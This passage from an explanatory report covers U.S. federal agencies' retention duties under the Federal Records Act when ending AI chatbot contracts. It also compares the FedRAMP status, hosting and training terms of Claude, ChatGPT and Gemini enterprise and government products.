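Conversations remain stored after employees stop logging in, and the retention settings still apply to them. If administrators had chosen to delete everything after 30 days, the system would keep deleting conversations each day as they reached that age. The agency should first switch off automatic deletion, if the order lets administrators keep their access. An order that bans all "use" without an exception for retrieving data could make it hard for the agency to meet its other legal duties.

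The most important of those duties comes from the Federal Records Act. A federal record is recorded information, in any form, that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and keeps, or ought to keep, as evidence of its activities or for its content. Such information is a federal record even if it is on a private company's server. An agency may destroy records only under a schedule approved by the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives.

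Many chats will have little value as records. A request to shorten an email is probably a transitory record, which the government's general records schedule lets agencies destroy once they no longer need it. But a chat in which an official compares the grounds for refusing a grant might document the decision better than anything in the official file. The agency has to separate the two kinds of chat, and it may not have done so by the day of the order.

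Ending the contract triggers the vendor's duty to delete the agency's data. If the agency terminates immediately and gives no other instruction, a vendor that follows the clause could erase records the agency had to keep. The duty applies "unless otherwise directed in writing", so the contracting officer can tell the reseller in writing to hold the data until the agency has exported and checked it. The reseller must then pass the instruction to the AI company, and the AI company to its host, before anyone starts deleting.

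It would be safer to suspend use before terminating. The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, where the June draft had allowed suspension until the contractor fixed performance problems, according to Will. Suspension stops the employees' activity but leaves the contract in place, so the deletion duty should not yet apply. The agency could then work in this order:

1. Suspend employees' access, keep the administrators' access and turn off automatic deletion.
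2. Send a written instruction to preserve the data.
3. Export the conversations and attached files, and test that the agency can open and search them.
4. Terminate the contract, direct the vendor to delete everything and obtain the written record.

The third step depends on the vendor's tools. The March draft would have required tools for exporting all Government Data, including conversation histories and uploaded documents, in open formats that another system could read. Will's and Zava's accounts of the final clause don't mention this requirement, so before buying, an agency should confirm that the product can export a year of conversations with their dates, authors and attachments.

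If the government issued the order because it thinks the vendor is a security risk, however, each extra week that the conversations stay on the vendor's servers prolongs the exposure. The agency can shorten the delay by exporting everything first and sorting it later on its own systems, but it would probably pay for this work itself. The final clause makes contractors liable for some decommissioning costs, up to 25% of the affected order, only when the government terminates for cause. A political decision to drop a vendor is not in itself a breach by the contractor.

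If an agency's contract lacks the clause, the vendor's standard terms would determine how long the data is kept after the account closes, and the agency might have only a few weeks to retrieve it. The agency would still have the same duties under the Federal Records Act. If the vendor deleted records on schedule because nobody told it to wait, the agency, not the vendor, would have to report the loss to the Archivist.

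## Enterprise and Government products

The version of a product an agency bought partly determines how it would retrieve its conversations and who could read them in the meantime. Claude Enterprise stores conversations on servers, where an administrator can export them, while Claude for Government leaves them on each employee's computer.

An Enterprise product is a vendor's commercial service for organisations, and a Government product is a version for public bodies. These names do not reliably distinguish the products. OpenAI, for example, has the standard ChatGPT Enterprise; ChatGPT FedRAMP, a restricted configuration of it; and ChatGPT Gov, which an agency installs and manages in its own Microsoft Azure cloud environment.

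### What differs between the versions

According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, the Government product is a desktop application that connects to a dedicated environment inside a cloud service run by the software company Palantir. Palantir's service already had a FedRAMP authorisation, so Anthropic could sell Claude to agencies without first obtaining its own.

According to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, the application in this version sends prompts to a model inside the authorised environment, and the service in between records metadata about each request but not its text. The application sends Anthropic no usage or error reports. Anthropic says it can't view the conversations, which is better protection than a rule against looking at stored ones. However, a month of metadata from one office could count as Government Usage Context under GSA's clause.

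The design makes record-keeping harder. Chat histories are stored only on the computers where the chats took place, and the compliance tool for administrators records sign-ins and settings but not conversations. If the government ordered agencies to stop using Claude, an agency without backups would have to collect the chats from each computer.

Government versions also tend to have fewer features. Claude for Government has no web or mobile version, and it gained the coding tool Claude Code only in July 2026, as a public beta. ChatGPT FedRAMP has only the basic chat mode on the web. Its searches use OpenAI's stored copy of the web, so results may be out of date. Claude for Government can search the live web, but the query then leaves the authorised environment. By default, Claude first rewrites the query in generic terms and the user approves the exact text.

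New models now reach the Government versions fairly quickly. Anthropic says Claude for Government typically receives them shortly after commercial release, and OpenAI generally offers its latest model family in the FedRAMP version of its API (the interface through which an agency's own software calls a model). Agencies that use Claude through Amazon's government cloud may wait longer, because Amazon authorises each model separately.

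A vendor's enterprise and government products can carry the same promise not to train on customer data. OpenAI says in *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* that it does not train models on customer data in the FedRAMP version and that the retention policies are identical to ChatGPT Enterprise's. An agency would therefore gain nothing by choosing the FedRAMP version only to keep its data out of training.

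Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a reseller's guide to the $1 Claude offer, lists "not used for training" under Claude for Enterprise but not under Claude for Government. The omission probably doesn't mean the Government product is worse on this point, since Anthropic's standard commercial terms bar training and the Government service doesn't keep the text of conversations. But an agency can't learn a product's training terms from its name or a list of selling points.

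### What a FedRAMP authorisation checks

GSA (2025) describes FedRAMP's security assessments as standardised and reusable. A provider submits evidence on areas such as access control, encryption, monitoring and incident response. Agencies can then review that evidence instead of starting a new assessment, and the provider must keep reporting after it is approved.

FedRAMP has two authorization routes. Rev5, the older one, relies on extensive written documentation. FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, relies more on automated checks and is meant to be faster.

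The traditional levels are Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm a breach would cause. High is for unclassified data whose loss could have severe or catastrophic effects, such as some law enforcement or health records. A High authorisation doesn't cover classified information, and some unclassified data is subject to additional rules. For example, Anthropic tells customers with export-controlled military data to use Claude through Amazon's government cloud, because Claude for Government's High authorisation isn't enough for that data.

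In 2026, FedRAMP renamed "authorization" to "certification" and replaced its three levels with four classes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Moderate corresponds to Class C and High to Class D. Vendors and GSA still mostly use the old terms.

A FedRAMP authorisation applies to a cloud service, not to the model running in it, so it is no evidence that the model's answers are accurate. It doesn't cover training either. FedRAMP came closest to addressing training in August 2025, when it began prioritising some AI services. To qualify for priority, a provider had to guarantee that "any model information from training on customer data" would stay in the customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise (FedRAMP, 2025). This condition restricts where the results of training may go but doesn't prohibit training.

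### GSA's authority to use ChatGPT Enterprise

GSA had an "authority to use" for ChatGPT Enterprise when it announced the first OpenAI deal, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*. The article described the term as a sign that a product had met security and compliance requirements. That is accurate, but it doesn't specify whose requirements the product had met or who was authorized to use it.

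An authority to use generally means, in federal practice, that one agency has reviewed a security package somebody else prepared and has accepted the remaining risk for its own purposes. The more familiar authority to operate is a similar approval for running a system. FedRAMP dropped the word "authorization" partly because people confused its approval with an agency's.

GSA's decision therefore covered only GSA. Another agency could consult it, and GSA encourages agencies to build on each other's approvals, but each agency still needs its own. The number of earlier approvals roughly indicates how much existing work an agency can build on. FedRAMP counts one agency letter for OpenAI's service, compared with six authorisations and 23 reuses for the Palantir service that hosts Claude for Government.

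### OpenAI

When GSA announced the first deal in August 2025, ChatGPT Enterprise had no FedRAMP authorisation. Later that month, it was the first service on FedRAMP's priority list, and OpenAI planned to complete the Low level by early November.

OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP Moderate authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API on April 27, 2026. FedRAMP dates the certification to January 9, and neither organisation explains the difference. By the earlier date, agencies had already been able to buy the product for at least five months.

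The announcement is easy to misread because it used the name ChatGPT Enterprise for what OpenAI now calls ChatGPT FedRAMP. An agency can't convert an ordinary Enterprise workspace into a FedRAMP one. OpenAI has to create a new workspace and move the users and their conversations to it, and then the administrators have to set it up again. An agency that signed up in August 2025 and never moved is very probably still not using the authorised service. Later buyers may have had the authorised service from the start, since Carahsoft was advertising a "FedRAMP-authorized" version before the first deal ended.

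In the 2026 renewal, GSA extended the discount to ChatGPT models "including those in FedRAMP-authorized environments", but did not name the environments. OpenAI lists ChatGPT FedRAMP and the FedRAMP API at the Moderate level. It also lists versions of its API and its Codex coding tool at the High level, in Amazon's government cloud. GSA's phrase almost certainly covers the Moderate products. It may also cover the Amazon versions, because agencies can order through "supported cloud marketplaces".

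The word "including" means the discount also applies outside those environments. An agency could pay the OneGov price and receive an ordinary workspace, especially since GSA's price list shows the product only as "ChatGPT Enterprise". The order should name the FedRAMP workspace if the agency needs it.

### Anthropic

GSA connected FedRAMP High and "sensitive unclassified work" with only one of the two products in Anthropic's 2025 deal, Claude for Government. Carahsoft's guide made the same distinction and gave law enforcement data and controlled unclassified information (CUI) as examples of what Claude for Government could handle. CUI is unclassified information that law or policy requires agencies to protect.

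The High authorisation belongs to Palantir's cloud service. FedRAMP's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service* entry dates it to November 19, 2024, about five months before Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would offer Claude this way. That is when Palantir's environment qualified, so the date doesn't show when anyone assessed Claude inside it.

Claude Enterprise has no FedRAMP authorisation. It is "in process" for Moderate authorisation through FedRAMP 20x, and Anthropic has not given a completion date. GSA's buying guidance accepts providers that are still seeking authorisation, so this status is sufficient.

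Anthropic says in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that the new deal's discount applies to Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the Claude API, although GSA's price list of November 25, 2026 includes only Claude Enterprise. Descriptions of the old deal omitted Claude Enterprise instead. Anthropic at one point told customers that the $1 offer was for Claude for Government only, and Wilkinson described the extended offer the same way.

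The Government product is therefore very likely still covered, and GSA's list is probably abbreviated. Since Anthropic's announcement doesn't bind a reseller, an agency should make sure its quote lists Claude for Government and shows the discount. Agencies that get Claude through Amazon or Google may have to wait for the discount, because Anthropic said in October that it would reach cloud providers "in the coming months".

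### Google

Google offered only one product under OneGov, Gemini for Government. Dahut (2025) wrote in *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* that it "includes FedRAMP High-authorized security and compliance features". In FedScoop's *Google’s ‘Gemini for Government’ offers AI platform to federal agencies*, a Google spokesperson said that the individual features had High authorisation, but that Google was still evaluating the compliance strategy for the platform as a whole.

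The distinction matters because the platform combines search, the research tool NotebookLM, image and video generation, connections to an agency's own data, and a gallery of AI agents that includes some from other companies. If an employee passes a document from an authorised search tool to another company's agent, the search tool's authorisation does not show that the agent is authorised too. An agency buying Gemini today should check the FedRAMP Marketplace, the public list of authorised services, for each feature it plans to turn on.

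### The products compared

| Product | FedRAMP authorisation | Data the vendor has in mind | Hosting | Training on customer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise, ordinary workspace | None (2026) | General business data (2025) | OpenAI's commercial service (2026) | OpenAI promises not to (August 2025) |
| ChatGPT FedRAMP | Moderate (FedRAMP: January 2026; OpenAI: April 2026) | Agencies' internal data for civilian work (late 2026) | Separate OpenAI workspace (2026) | Same promise (2026) |
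| Claude Enterprise | None; in process for Moderate (October 2026) | Work that doesn't require FedRAMP; customers decide about CUI (late 2026) | Anthropic's commercial service (2026) | Standard terms bar it (2025) |
| Claude for Government | High, through Palantir (November 2024) | CUI and high-impact unclassified data (late 2026) | Palantir's environment, with chats on the user's computer (2026) | Probably the same terms (2025); the service keeps no conversation text (2026) |
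| Gemini for Government | High for individual features; platform under evaluation (August 2025) | Depends on the feature (August 2025) | Google's cloud (August 2025) | Google Cloud's terms bar it without the customer's permission or instruction (2025) |

### Uploading a CUI document

Suppose an engineer at a federal agency has a Claude Enterprise account and wants a summary of a dam inspection report. The agency has marked the report as CUI because it describes weak points that an attacker could exploit.

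Anthropic has changed its guidance on whether Claude Enterprise is suitable for controlled unclassified information (CUI). On a help page that appears to date from the first half of 2026, it said that an outside attestation showed that the product "meets compliance requirements" for CUI. In newer guidance, it says that the attestation is "not a government authorization" and that customers determine whether the product is suitable.

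The attestation concerns SP 800-171, a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for how organisations outside the federal government should protect CUI on their own systems. A typical case is a manufacturer that keeps an agency's technical drawings on its own network. The current version, revision 3, has 97 requirements covering areas such as access control, audit logs and incident response. The attestation means that an outside assessor concluded that Claude Enterprise met those requirements. Customers can read Anthropic's letter only under a non-disclosure agreement.

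This evidence is useful, and an agency's security staff would find much of it familiar, because NIST drew the requirements from the same catalogue of security controls that FedRAMP uses for its Rev5 assessments. But no government body reviewed the result, and a letter describes a product at one point in time, whereas a FedRAMP provider has to keep reporting.

The bigger problem is that the standard's purpose makes the attestation a better fit for a contractor using Claude Enterprise for its own work than for the engineer's agency. When a company runs a cloud service to process an agency's own documents, federal rules generally treat the service as a system operated on the agency's behalf. Such systems come under FedRAMP and the agency's authorisation process.

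The agency's authorising official makes the decision, not Anthropic, GSA or the engineer. This senior official accepts the security risk of a system in writing and sets the kinds of data it may hold, and would normally rely on the agency's security staff. Some CUI also carries its own restrictions, for example on who may receive it, and these still apply after the official approves a chatbot.

Claude for Government would be the easiest to approve, because it has a High authorisation and Anthropic says CUI may go into it. ChatGPT FedRAMP is also plausible, since the baseline in the federal CUI rules is moderate confidentiality protection, though OpenAI recommends ChatGPT Gov and Amazon's government cloud for more sensitive work. The official would have to justify relying on a private letter for Claude Enterprise when an authorised version of the same product is available at the same discount.

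The engineer would break the agency's rules on CUI by uploading the report to Claude Enterprise without approval. Anthropic's terms would still bar the company from training on the file, and GSA's clause would still protect the file if the contract included that clause.
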